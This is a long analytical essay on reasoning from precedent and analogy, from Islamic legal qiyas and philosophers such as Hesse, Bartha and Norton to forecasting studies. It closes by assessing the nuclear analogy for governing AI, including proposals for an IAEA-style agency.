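His reliance on revelation limits what the equivalence thesis can offer. In law, the thesis makes analogy as strong as demonstration wherever a text gives the reason. Elsewhere its main effect is to weaken the syllogism, because a doctor or a merchant has no text to supply the general premise and has to infer it from cases.

Even in law, a text often gives the ruling without the reason, as with the Prophet's rule about trading gold, silver and four foods. Hanafis think the rule covers iron and Shafi'is think it does not, and both can put their arguments into valid syllogisms. To choose between them, a jurist has to go back to the six goods and ask what they have in common.

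## When the precedent is an event and not a ruling

Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists disagree about whether the Prophet's trading rule covers iron, but both accept that he made the rule. Someone who argues from the history of technology starts instead from an event, such as a fall in deaths after a government began to license some machine. He wants to use it to support a causal claim (licences make technologies safer), a forecast (they would make AI safer) or a recommendation (governments should license AI). No lawgiver vouches for the fall in deaths, so he has to show from evidence that it happened, and why.

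### Extending a norm and extending a forecast

A single court case can serve as either kind of precedent. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to protect consumers who have no chance to examine the product first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), later judges extended this principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse, but not to a defective crane, because the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

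In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the House of Lords decided the legal question on the assumption that a snail in Mrs Donoghue's ginger beer had made her ill. The parties settled before any court heard the evidence, so nobody ever found out whether there was a snail. This didn't weaken the precedent, because later judges were extending a rule about what manufacturers owe to consumers. But if a doctor had cited the case as evidence that snails in ginger beer make people ill, it would have mattered whether the snail existed.

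The word "reason" also means something different for events. The operative reason for the ban on wine, as al-Ghazali understood it, is what God banned wine for. The operative reason for an event is its cause, which works whether or not anyone had a purpose. Al-Ghazali's test of relevance, which asks what human interest a ruling protects, therefore does not work for events. We cannot infer that licences reduced deaths from the fact that it is good for deaths to fall. The officials who introduced the licences may well have wanted to reduce deaths, but that explains why the licences existed, not whether they worked.

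Recommendations also need a general premise. Aristotle's stock example of arguing from a past case was about whether Athens should fight its neighbour Thebes. The Thebans had fought their neighbours, the Phocians, and it had been an evil for them. So fighting one's neighbours is an evil, and it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight the Thebans. Like Ibn Taymiyya's version of the argument about date wine, this goes from one case to a general premise and from there to a new case.

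Aristotle's word "evil" combines a forecast that Athens would lose lives and money in the war with a judgement that these losses would outweigh any gains. An Athenian could accept the forecast and still vote for war. A jurist who concludes that an act is "forbidden" doesn't need a further judgement of this kind, because the word already means that people must not do it.

### Hesse's causal requirement

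Logic textbooks often teach that the more features two things share, the better the analogy between them. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that they have inhabitants too.

Counting similarities goes wrong because many of them have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "is the same colour as" behaves among swans as "is the same length as" behaves among line segments. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same holds for the lengths of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

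Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces the simple table with which she compared the Earth and the moon:

| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical |
| Atmosphere | No atmosphere |
| Humans | ? |

Hesse called the relations across the table horizontal and the relations down each column vertical. Her main requirement was that the vertical relations be causal. The Earth's shape does little to explain why people live on it, so the moon's roundness is hardly a reason to expect people there. The Earth's atmosphere helps explain why people live on it, so the moon's lack of one is a strong reason not to expect people there.

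Hesse also required some observable likeness between the two things, and ruled out an analogy if an essential property of the familiar thing was known to be missing from the other. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, which helped them describe how it spreads. But the amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and in the nineteenth century physicists found that the amount of heat does not, because heat can turn into work. By Hesse's test, that finding rules out the analogy.

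Her causal requirement may be too strict for science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, so he suspected they would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but his argument was good and its conclusion was correct.

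Arguments from historical precedent rarely have the advantages of Franklin's. The properties he listed had turned up together in the laboratory again and again, whereas a historian of technology may have only one instance of a successful policy. Franklin also ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made." A government considering a worldwide treaty cannot first test one in a laboratory. So Hesse's requirement seems about right for arguments from precedent, even if scientists can sometimes do without it.

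Hesse's earlier paper, *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964), raises a more awkward problem. Any two real cases have known differences, so whoever compares them must ignore some of them. One could justify this with a causal law that shows which differences matter. But people can only have arrived at such a law by ignoring differences between earlier cases, and that needs justifying too.

She found that the best-known inductive logic of the time, by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, could not handle this. Suppose that two things share many properties, and the first has a further one. In Carnap's original system, once the evidence included a known difference between the two, the chance that the second also had the further property stayed at one half, its value before any evidence, no matter how many properties they shared.

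Taken at face value, this would have proved Ibn Hazm right about likeness in general. Hesse treated it as a fault in the system. She thought that finding a property in platinum should make it more likely that rhodium, a very similar metal, has it too, and should do so more than finding it in oxygen would. She showed that a later version of Carnap's system gave this result in simple cases. Bartha reports that she afterwards became more pessimistic about finding a logic of induction.

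A policymaker therefore has no formula for deciding how much weight to give a similarity between AI and an earlier technology. To judge which differences matter, she needs causal knowledge that comes mostly from other cases.

### Bartha on plausibility

The philosopher Paul Bartha kept Hesse's table but dropped her requirement of a causal connection. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) restates the two principles of his theory. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear causal, logical or explanatory connection in the familiar case between the known similarities and the feature the argument carries over. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the new case.

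To apply these principles, one lists the critical factors, Bartha's term for the features that are essential to the connection. The argument passes if the new case is known to have at least one of them and is not known to lack any.

This is a low bar, and Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, explains why it may still be reasonable. Someone shopping for a used car is seriously considering a red 2006 Toyota Prius. She sees another red Toyota on the lot but doesn't yet know its model or year. Nothing she knows counts against the second car, so if the first is worth considering, the second should be too. The resemblance gives her good reason to ask about the second car, though not to buy it.

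In Bartha's theory, a plausible conclusion is one that deserves investigation, not necessarily one that is likely to be true. In 1934, for example, a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also relieve pain like morphine. The analogy gave him a good reason to test the compound, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did relieve pain.

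The result of Bartha's test also depends on what people know at the time. Easwaran follows Reid's argument as astronomers learned more about Mars. The planet turned out to lack the atmosphere and liquid water that life on Earth needs, which seemed to defeat the argument until researchers found that Mars had both several billion years ago. Its cold looked like another relevant difference until biologists found organisms living in Antarctic ice and rocks. Then some scientists suggested that life on Earth began in tide pools. Mars's moons are too small to raise tides, so there may be a relevant difference after all.

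The argument is easiest to pass when people know least, because only known differences count. That does little harm if the conclusion is only that something should be investigated, but it is a problem with a technology as new as AI. It is easy to say that nobody has found a relevant difference between AI and some earlier technology when few people have looked for one. Anyone who wants governments to act on the precedent needs some substitute for Schaumann's tests.

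### Norton on local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks the search for general tests of analogy is a mistake. A chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021) argues that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the two things compared, and that no rule about the form of the argument can replace that fact.

His leading example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo reported seeing points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part. On Earth, mountain peaks catch the sun at dawn while the plains are still dark, so he concluded that the points were peaks. He worked out that the highest was about four miles tall.

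Norton thinks the Moon's likeness to the Earth contributed very little to Galileo's argument that the Moon has mountains. Galileo needed the fact that the moving dark patches were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, and the rest is geometry. Any uneven object under a lamp would have served as well as the Earth. Norton suggests the face of someone turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up first. All the risk lay in accepting that the patches were shadows, since something else might have produced the same pattern.

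Norton calls a fact of this kind the "fact of analogy". He advises people who doubt an analogy to investigate that fact rather than weigh similarities and differences. He thinks the usual warnings against false analogies help little, because an analogy looks false only to someone who already knows it fails. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound needs air and water waves need water. Light strongly resembled both, so they wrongly inferred that it needs a medium too.

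The same analogy can be good for some purposes and bad for others. In the 1930s physicists described the atomic nucleus as if it were a drop of liquid. When John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later compared the model's predictions with measurements, they found that it was poor at describing the energy levels of nuclei but good at predicting when a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. Arguing about whether a nucleus is "really" like a drop would have been pointless, and arguing about whether AI is "really" like nuclear energy may be just as pointless without asking which conclusion the comparison has to support.

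Like Ibn Taymiyya, Norton thinks an inference gets its strength from its subject matter, not its form, though Ibn Taymiyya could take some general premises from revelation and Norton cannot. McCaskey argues in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction* that theories like Norton's prevailed throughout antiquity and again from the Renaissance to the mid-nineteenth century, which would make the idea older than either of them.

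Bartha's main objection is that Norton turns every analogy into Aristotle's argument about Thebes, which first finds a generalisation that covers both cases and then applies it to the new one. This fits Galileo, who already knew how shadows work. But archaeologists, for example, have interpreted motifs in ancient European cave art by comparing them with similar motifs that symbolise religious ideas and hallucinations for the San people of southern Africa. Nobody has a believable general law about human beings and motifs that covers both, so the archaeologists could not have started from one. If such a law exists, they hope to end up with it.

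Bartha seems right about how people come to think of analogies. As in the comparison with the San, people probably notice most parallels between AI and earlier technologies before they can state any principle behind them. But his defence supports only the conclusion that an idea deserves investigation. Anyone who forecasts what a policy will do, or asks a government to adopt it, is claiming more, and so needs what Norton asks for, which is a general claim that covers both technologies, with evidence for it.

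Norton offers little help with finding that claim. Bartha writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that accepting Norton's theory would leave most analogical arguments without useful criteria. One response is to look for criteria that suit a particular subject, as some philosophers of archaeology have done for comparisons between ancient and living peoples.

### Six conditions for an argument from precedent

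The list below is a new combination of the jurists' and these philosophers' requirements, meant for arguments that apply a conclusion about an earlier technology to AI.

An invented example shows how the conditions work. Some government began to license a type of factory machine, and over the next ten years the number of deaths from it fell by half. An analyst argues that licences for AI models would make fatal accidents with AI rarer too. Her argument is good only if it meets these conditions:

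1. The earlier outcome really happened. If the licensing office also changed which deaths it counted, the fall may exist only in its records.
2. She has identified the operative reason, which for an event means the cause. Deaths may have fallen because inspectors could recognise a dangerous machine and keep it off the market, or because manufacturers were building safer machines anyway.
3. The same reason is present in AI. If the inspectors' skill made the difference, then testers must be able to recognise a dangerous AI model before its release.
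4. No relevant difference blocks the conclusion. A factory machine stays much as the inspector saw it, but users can retrain an AI model that anyone may download.
5. If the conclusion is a recommendation, she states the value judgement behind it, for example that fewer deaths would be worth the expense and delay of licensing.
6. The conclusion is no stronger than the support. Evidence that makes licensing worth trying does not show that it will work.

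The first four resemble the traditional conditions of qiyas and Walton's critical questions. The jurists needed the other two less, because they were extending a ruling that was already a norm, and most of them openly described the result as probable.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. The analyst could say that deaths fell because of "government oversight", which AI could certainly have. But many governments have overseen things without making them safer, so oversight in general is a poor explanation of the fall. Or she could say that deaths fell because inspectors measured the thickness of a steel guard. That might be exactly right, but it wouldn't apply to AI, which has no steel guard. The description in the list, that inspectors could recognise a dangerous machine before anyone used it, is more specific than the first explanation and more general than the second.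 A vague reason applies easily to AI, so an argument that relies on one deserves suspicion.

The fourth condition is harder to meet with people than with planets or drugs, because people know about the precedent. A company that remembers how inspectors caught dangerous machines may design its products to pass the inspection. The earlier manufacturers had no such example to learn from, so the two cases differ. No one can check every difference, so this condition can only require that people who understand both technologies have looked seriously for one that would stop the cause from working and found none.

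Some comparisons don't have to meet all six conditions. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones. Someone who compares AI to electricity may only want a way of thinking about a technology with many uses, without predicting what will happen. The conditions apply once that person concludes that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did, or that governments should regulate it as a utility.

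### A worked example

An argument can seem reasonable at every step and still give weak support to its conclusion. For example, suppose the analyst is sure that deaths from the machines fell, and assigns a probability to each of the next three conditions. These probabilities are invented and are not an estimate of what licensing AI would do.

She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that deaths fell because inspectors could recognise dangerous machines. If they did, she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that testers can do the same for AI models. If both of these things are true, she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that no relevant difference blocks the conclusion. The chance that all three conditions hold is then

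0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294.

She can multiply the numbers because she estimated each one assuming that the earlier conditions hold. If she had estimated each condition separately, she would also need to know how they depend on one another.

So she considers each condition more likely than not, but the chance that they all hold is under a third. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, though. Perhaps licences would reduce accidents simply by making developers slow down. Suppose that she puts the chance of this at 0.2 if any of the three conditions fails. The overall chance that licences would make fatal accidents with AI rarer is then

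0.294 + (0.706 × 0.2) = 0.435,

or about 0.44. The table shows where the figure comes from.

| Situation | Its chance | Chance that licences work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.294 | 1 | 0.294 |
| The inspectors' skill was not the cause | 0.300 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| It was the cause, but AI testers lack such skill | 0.280 | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| Testers have the skill, but a relevant difference blocks the conclusion | 0.126 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
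| **Total** | 1 | | **0.435** |

If the analyst would also have said 0.2 before she heard about the machines, the precedent has more than doubled her confidence, but she should still think the licences would probably fail. People who defend precedents tend to notice the increase, while critics notice that the conclusion is unproved, and in a case like this both are right.

The calculation is generous in assuming that licences would certainly work if all three conditions held. Ibn Taymiyya could assume that a ruling follows wherever its cause is present, but causes in history often only make an outcome more likely. If licences would work four times out of five when the conditions hold, the total drops to about 0.38. Using 0.2 in three different rows is also crude. If the licences turned out to have done nothing for the machines, she would probably want a lower number there.

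The example also shows how little further historical evidence can add. Suppose historians proved beyond doubt that the inspectors' skill caused the fall in deaths. The first number would rise from 0.7 to 1, and the total would rise from 0.44 to about 0.54. More history could not raise it further, because the other two numbers depend on AI. If she instead learned enough about the testing of AI models to raise 0.6 to 0.9, the total would be about 0.55, slightly higher than with complete certainty about the precedent.

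None of these totals shows whether a government should introduce licences. That depends on a value judgement about the drawbacks of licences and the benefit of fewer accidents. Suppose the analyst values the fall in accidents at 100 units and puts the drawbacks of licensing at 30 units, whether or not it works. With a 0.44 chance of success, the expected benefit is 44 units, so licences are worth having even though they will probably fail. A colleague who agrees about the machines, AI and the 0.44 but worries more about delay might put the drawbacks at 50 units, and would then advise against licences.

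## How well conclusions drawn from past cases have held up

The analyst who wanted to license AI models had to invent her probabilities. For some other kinds of forecast, researchers have measured how often people were right, either by waiting for the outcome or by disguising an old case whose outcome they knew. Most of these tests concern subjects such as strikes, takeovers and railway budgets, which have many more precedents than AI does.

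### Structured analogies

Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparing it with Milford Haven in Wales. They thought Milford Haven was the most similar site and considered no others. Two researchers objected that it had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The officials' argument had failed the simplest of the six conditions for an argument from precedent, that the earlier outcome really happened.

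In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people usually stop looking once they find one analogy that supports their forecast, so they designed a procedure to prevent this. An administrator describes a situation to several experts and gives them a list of possible outcomes. Each expert names as many similar cases as possible, notes the similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list closest to what happened in each case. The administrator then forecasts the outcome picked for the case with the highest rating.

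They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. In one, a country moved troops to its border and threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam, and the experts had to predict whether the neighbour would release more water. Other experts forecast the outcomes of the same conflicts using unaided judgement.

| Conflict | Guessing (% right) | Unaided judgement (% right) | Structured analogies (% right) |
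|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players' pay | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Supermarket deal | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Water dispute | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| **Average** | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did little better than guessing, and forecasts based on analogies were more accurate than theirs in seven of the eight conflicts. But about three-quarters of the total gain came from two conflicts, the one over players' pay and the one over water. The gain across the other six averaged less than five percentage points.

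Experts who recalled a single analogy were right 38 percent of the time, and those who recalled two or more were right 56 percent of the time. Those in the second group who also had direct experience of the closest case were right 60 percent of the time, though on only 23 forecasts. Perhaps people who know several similar disputes are better at picking the closest one. The extra cases don't seem to have helped by adding evidence, because accuracy fell to about 40 percent when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies.

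After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, which contradicted the analogies in 22 cases. The experts were right in a quarter of those cases, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45 percent.

The main weakness of the design is that it did not randomly assign experts to methods. Green and Armstrong also moved 44 forecasts into the unaided group because the experts had tried to think of analogies and failed. So the 46 percent describes experts who could name a similar case, who may understand that kind of dispute better anyway. However, experts with five or more years of experience in managing conflicts did slightly worse than the rest. The companion study *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004) found that neither unaided experts nor unaided novices did much better than guessing.

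Those 44 failures matter for AI. Nearly a third of the attempts to use analogies produced none, even though strikes and company takeovers have a long history. The experts also chose from a list of three to six outcomes, one of which was close to the truth. Nobody can give a government such a list for a technology that is still changing.

### Later tests with fewer precedents

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested forecasts for two kinds of policy that governments had rarely tried, which makes it a closer match for AI. The policies were a subsidy of up to €400 for students who bought laptops and free training in internet safety for parents. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and twenty used a simpler form of structured analogies in which they made the final forecast themselves. This was probably a weaker version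 of the method, since Green and Armstrong had found that forecasts derived from the analogies by rule were more accurate than the experts' own.

The average error was 87 percent of the true figure with analogies and 95 percent with unaided judgement, an improvement of 8.4 percent. Analogies did worse on two of the five questions, and the overall gain depends on a single question, about how many weeks it would take for half the eligible students to join the scheme. Without that question, the average error is about 72 percent with analogies and about 65 percent with unaided judgement. The experts had recalled only about one analogy each.

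The best forecasts in that study came from five experts who met, pooled their analogies and argued until they agreed. Their average error was 43 percent. But this was only one group, and all five members ranked high in expertise, which could explain the result as much as the method does.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tried the same methods on business students. The students read about a disguised space mission and forecast how far it would achieve its scientific objectives by choosing one of five bands, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. They scored 22.6 percent unaided, 27.3 percent with analogies two days later, and 57.1 percent in groups a few days after that.

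These figures support analogies less than they appear to. The first equals 12 right answers out of 53, and the second equals 12 out of 44, although the paper gives 45 participants. It seems that the number of right answers stayed the same and the percentage rose because fewer students took part. The groups' score fits four right answers out of seven, although the paper describes eight groups. Because the same students used each method in turn, some of the groups' improvement could come from having already thought about the mission twice.

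Litsiou and colleagues also cite a later summary by Armstrong and Green of ten comparisons from three studies, in which structured analogies cut forecasting errors by 40 percent on average. Together, the tests give fair grounds for listing several precedents instead of relying on one, especially if other people can challenge the list. They give little reason to expect accurate forecasts where close precedents are scarce.

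### Reference class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a small team designing a school curriculum in Israel. He asked the members how long it would take to prepare a proposal, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. About 40 percent of the teams he could remember had given up. The others had all taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

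Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this way of thinking the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn it into a method called reference class forecasting. A planner collects data on finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each went over budget, and raises the estimate for the new project to match. According to Flyvbjerg's data on railways, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget should add 40 percent to the estimate. To cut the risk of an overrun to 10 percent, the planner should add 68 percent instead.

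The planner doesn't need to know why earlier railways cost too much. In al-Ghazali's terms, the method is closer to induction than to analogy, because it generalises from many cases without identifying an operative reason. This saves the planner a difficult search, but it gives him no way to tell whether a new feature of his own railway matters.

The British government made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the change. On average they cost 5 percent more than planned, compared with 38 percent in an earlier government review of 50 public projects. The British aimed for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 62 percent of the projects did so. American officials, who did not use the method, aimed for a 70 percent chance, but only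 53 percent of 68 projects stayed within budget.

Park's study is the best evidence that reasoning from past cases can improve real decisions, because she studied forecasts that officials used. Her comparison with earlier projects is less reliable. The government had not kept their records, so she had to rely on the review's figures. She also counted only completed projects, and only the overruns that came after the final decision to build.

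The method improved the average much more than it improved individual forecasts. One British project still went 176 percent over budget, and another came in 58 percent under. A good average is very useful to a country that builds dozens of roads, because the errors partly cancel out. A government will probably decide only once whether to create an international AI agency, so it would have no other errors to offset a bad forecast.

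Other tests have given mixed results. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that most comparisons favoured the method, including one on 420 public buildings in Turkey. But Iceland's road planners had little to gain from it because their estimates were already good. A study of 57 hydroelectric dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some wasteful dams, but also enough worthwhile ones that the overall economic results would have been no better.

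An Australian study, *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, found that planners who estimated each risk separately came closer to the final cost than those who combined reference classes with a fixed allowance. But the first group's projects were waterworks and the second group's were roads, so the type of project may explain the difference.

The most direct criticism of reference class forecasting comes from a long case study of a Danish railway signalling programme, which had a budget of 23.6 billion kroner and missed its objectives even though its planners had used the method. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (2019) attributes this to the way estimates are negotiated among people with a stake in the result. The warning is plausible, because a planner who expects someone to add 40 percent can start with a lower number. But one failure is weak evidence against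 the method, since a budget with an even chance of holding should fail half the time.

All these tests depend on finding a suitable reference class. Cantarelli and colleagues explain that a broad class such as "roads" contains many projects that differ greatly from one another, while a narrow class contains closer matches but too few for reliable statistics. For nuclear power plants there may not be enough cases at all, and nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant. Researchers who wanted to estimate the cost of a fusion plant proposed using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Choosing a reference class for AI raises the same difficulty, and a statistical method cannot settle it, because someone must first decide which projects count as similar.

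### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In the summer of 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers debated whether to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. At a meeting on 21 July, Henry Cabot Lodge compared staying out to the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Others thought of Korea, where American troops had stopped the communist North from conquering the South. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, and predicted a disaster.

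*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) argues that analogies helped shape American decisions in Vietnam, whereas some historians think officials choose a policy first and use analogies to sell it. In Khong's account, analogies help officials define a problem, judge the stakes and find a response, and affect how they assess that response's chances of success, morality and dangers. Much of this influence came from the comparison with Korea. It made Vietnam look like an invasion that American soldiers could repel, but officials also took it as a warning that China might join in if they went too far, which helps explain why Johnson escalated gradually.

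*Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021), an article on the use of the Vietnam analogy in the Afghan war, quotes Khong's remark that decision makers pick analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities". In Khong's account, they also favour events that come easily to mind. Korea was such a precedent for Vietnam, since it was recent, in Asia, and divided between a communist north and a non-communist south. But Ball had pointed out in 1964 that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had an unstable government and a war with no clear beginning. A jurist would have called these relevant differences, because they affect whether foreign troops can win.

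Johnson's advisers did know how to look for such differences. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, concluded in a memorandum that the French defeat was not a useful analogy, because France had been a colonial power with a divided public at home. The advisers examined the precedent they disliked much more critically than the one they preferred.

Khong's study traces how a small group reasoned about one decision, so it provides no success rate. It also can't show what Johnson's advisers would have done without Korea in mind. Even the verdict on the analogies depends partly on hindsight. Dien Bien Phu was in the same country and involved some of the same Vietnamese commanders, but those similarities are rather superficial too. If the Americans had won, historians might now say that the comparison with Dien Bien Phu misled Ball.

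For AI, the study is most useful as a warning about which precedents people will use. Nuclear weapons come to mind easily because they are famous and frightening, whether or not the causes that shaped their control are present in AI.

### Whether comparisons persuade

A comparison can also change people's minds without being a good argument. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in an invented city, Addison. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it, but the crime figures were the same in both versions. Readers of the beast version were more likely to suggest stronger policing, while readers of the virus version were more likely to suggest social reforms. Hardly any of them thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most gave the figures as their reason.

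In 2014, Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers published a follow-up that added a version with no metaphor, which the original lacked. They found no effect of the metaphor in four experiments. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, and that the effect was still there when they updated the materials. An effect that depends this much on the wording and the year is probably small.

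Experiments of this kind can show how a comparison affects opinions, because researchers randomly assign which version each person reads, but they can't show whether the comparison is any good. Addison is fictional, so there is no fact about whether police or reforms would have worked better there.

Some experiments have tested metaphors for AI as product labels. In a 2020 study by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, people read a metaphor suggesting how competent a chat service was, then used the service, believing it was an AI. A human secretly supplied the answers in every case, yet people who had expected less rated the service more highly afterwards. The metaphor seems to have set expectations that the service then beat or missed. People in a policy debate can rarely check their expectations so quickly, so the result may not carry over to opinions about regulating AI.

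*From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study, asked members of the public for their own metaphors for AI. This is a good way to learn how they see the technology, since people may find it hard to describe their impressions directly. But it can't show whether a metaphor changes anyone's view. Someone who calls AI a thief may have come to distrust it because other people use that word, or may have chosen the word because she already distrusted it.

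## The nuclear precedent for governing AI

People probably cite nuclear technology more than any other precedent when they discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Some want an international agency to inspect AI laboratories. Others want a treaty to stop dangerous models from spreading, or a balance of threats like the one between the Cold War superpowers. These proposals draw on different parts of nuclear history, so a flaw in one does not necessarily affect the others.

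### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, then followed up their reference lists. She left out works that did not look closely at a nuclear case and works that made no recommendations about AI.

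Her criteria favour people who already thought that nuclear history held useful lessons. The review is therefore a good guide to the lessons they drew, but it can't show that those lessons are sound. The 43 studies also aren't independent evidence, since they mostly examine the same few events.

Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address:

- how societies first try to control a powerful new technology;
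- how rival states can compete over it without disaster;
- which international institutions and agreements could manage it;
- how a government should regulate its safety at home, for example by borrowing rules from nuclear power.

Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried to persuade his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. She found that he had limited success at best. Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, and found that Soviet spies got past even its security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because secrecy would not keep their rivals far enough behind to leave time for it.

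Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. Researchers borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence. They learn which policies failed, and they can point to radical plans that governments once took seriously.

She is right about the concepts, because nobody has to infer anything from nuclear history to use them. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of arms races with one of patent races and found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. That result depends on the model's assumptions about developers, not on whether anyone ever built a nuclear weapon.

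Warnings need more support than Hatz allows. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will also reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This forecast has to meet the same six conditions as a hopeful one, including that the reason for the Soviet refusal is present in the case of AI. Hatz adds that people also learn a lesson when they discover that some nuclear policy would fail for AI because the two differ. They do, but they learn it by studying AI, and nuclear history provides only the policy they examine.

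Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a time when great powers seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. This history is evidence that governments will discuss giving up a strategic technology, but not that they will do it, since they did not give up this one.

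### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. It inspects civil nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of the technology.

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning efforts to build AI far more capable than people. They wanted an authority that could inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* reports that Altman also cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate that May. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has pointed to the same model, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,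 has supported such an agency.

Proponents argue that nuclear technology and AI both offer great benefits and could cause a disaster that crosses borders, and that the world already has an institution that works for nuclear technology, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes that the agency dates from a tense phase of the Cold War. This supports the proponents' case because it means that rivalry between great powers does not always rule out a shared institution.

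The agency's record also helps them, and some of their critics praise it. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), an article for the think tank Chatham House, calls the agency's inspections extraordinarily successful, apart from missing Iraq's programme in the late 1980s. Inspectors found several other breaches and, except in North Korea, helped to reverse them. The article counted Iran among the successes, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so at least two governments did not think inspection was enough.

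### The case against it

Afina and Lewis object that the danger of nuclear weapons was plain from the start, whereas there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They also argue that inspectors can find nuclear material but not software. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Kahn and Horowitz make the second point in more detail. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient that nobody can do without. They think AI has no such ingredient.

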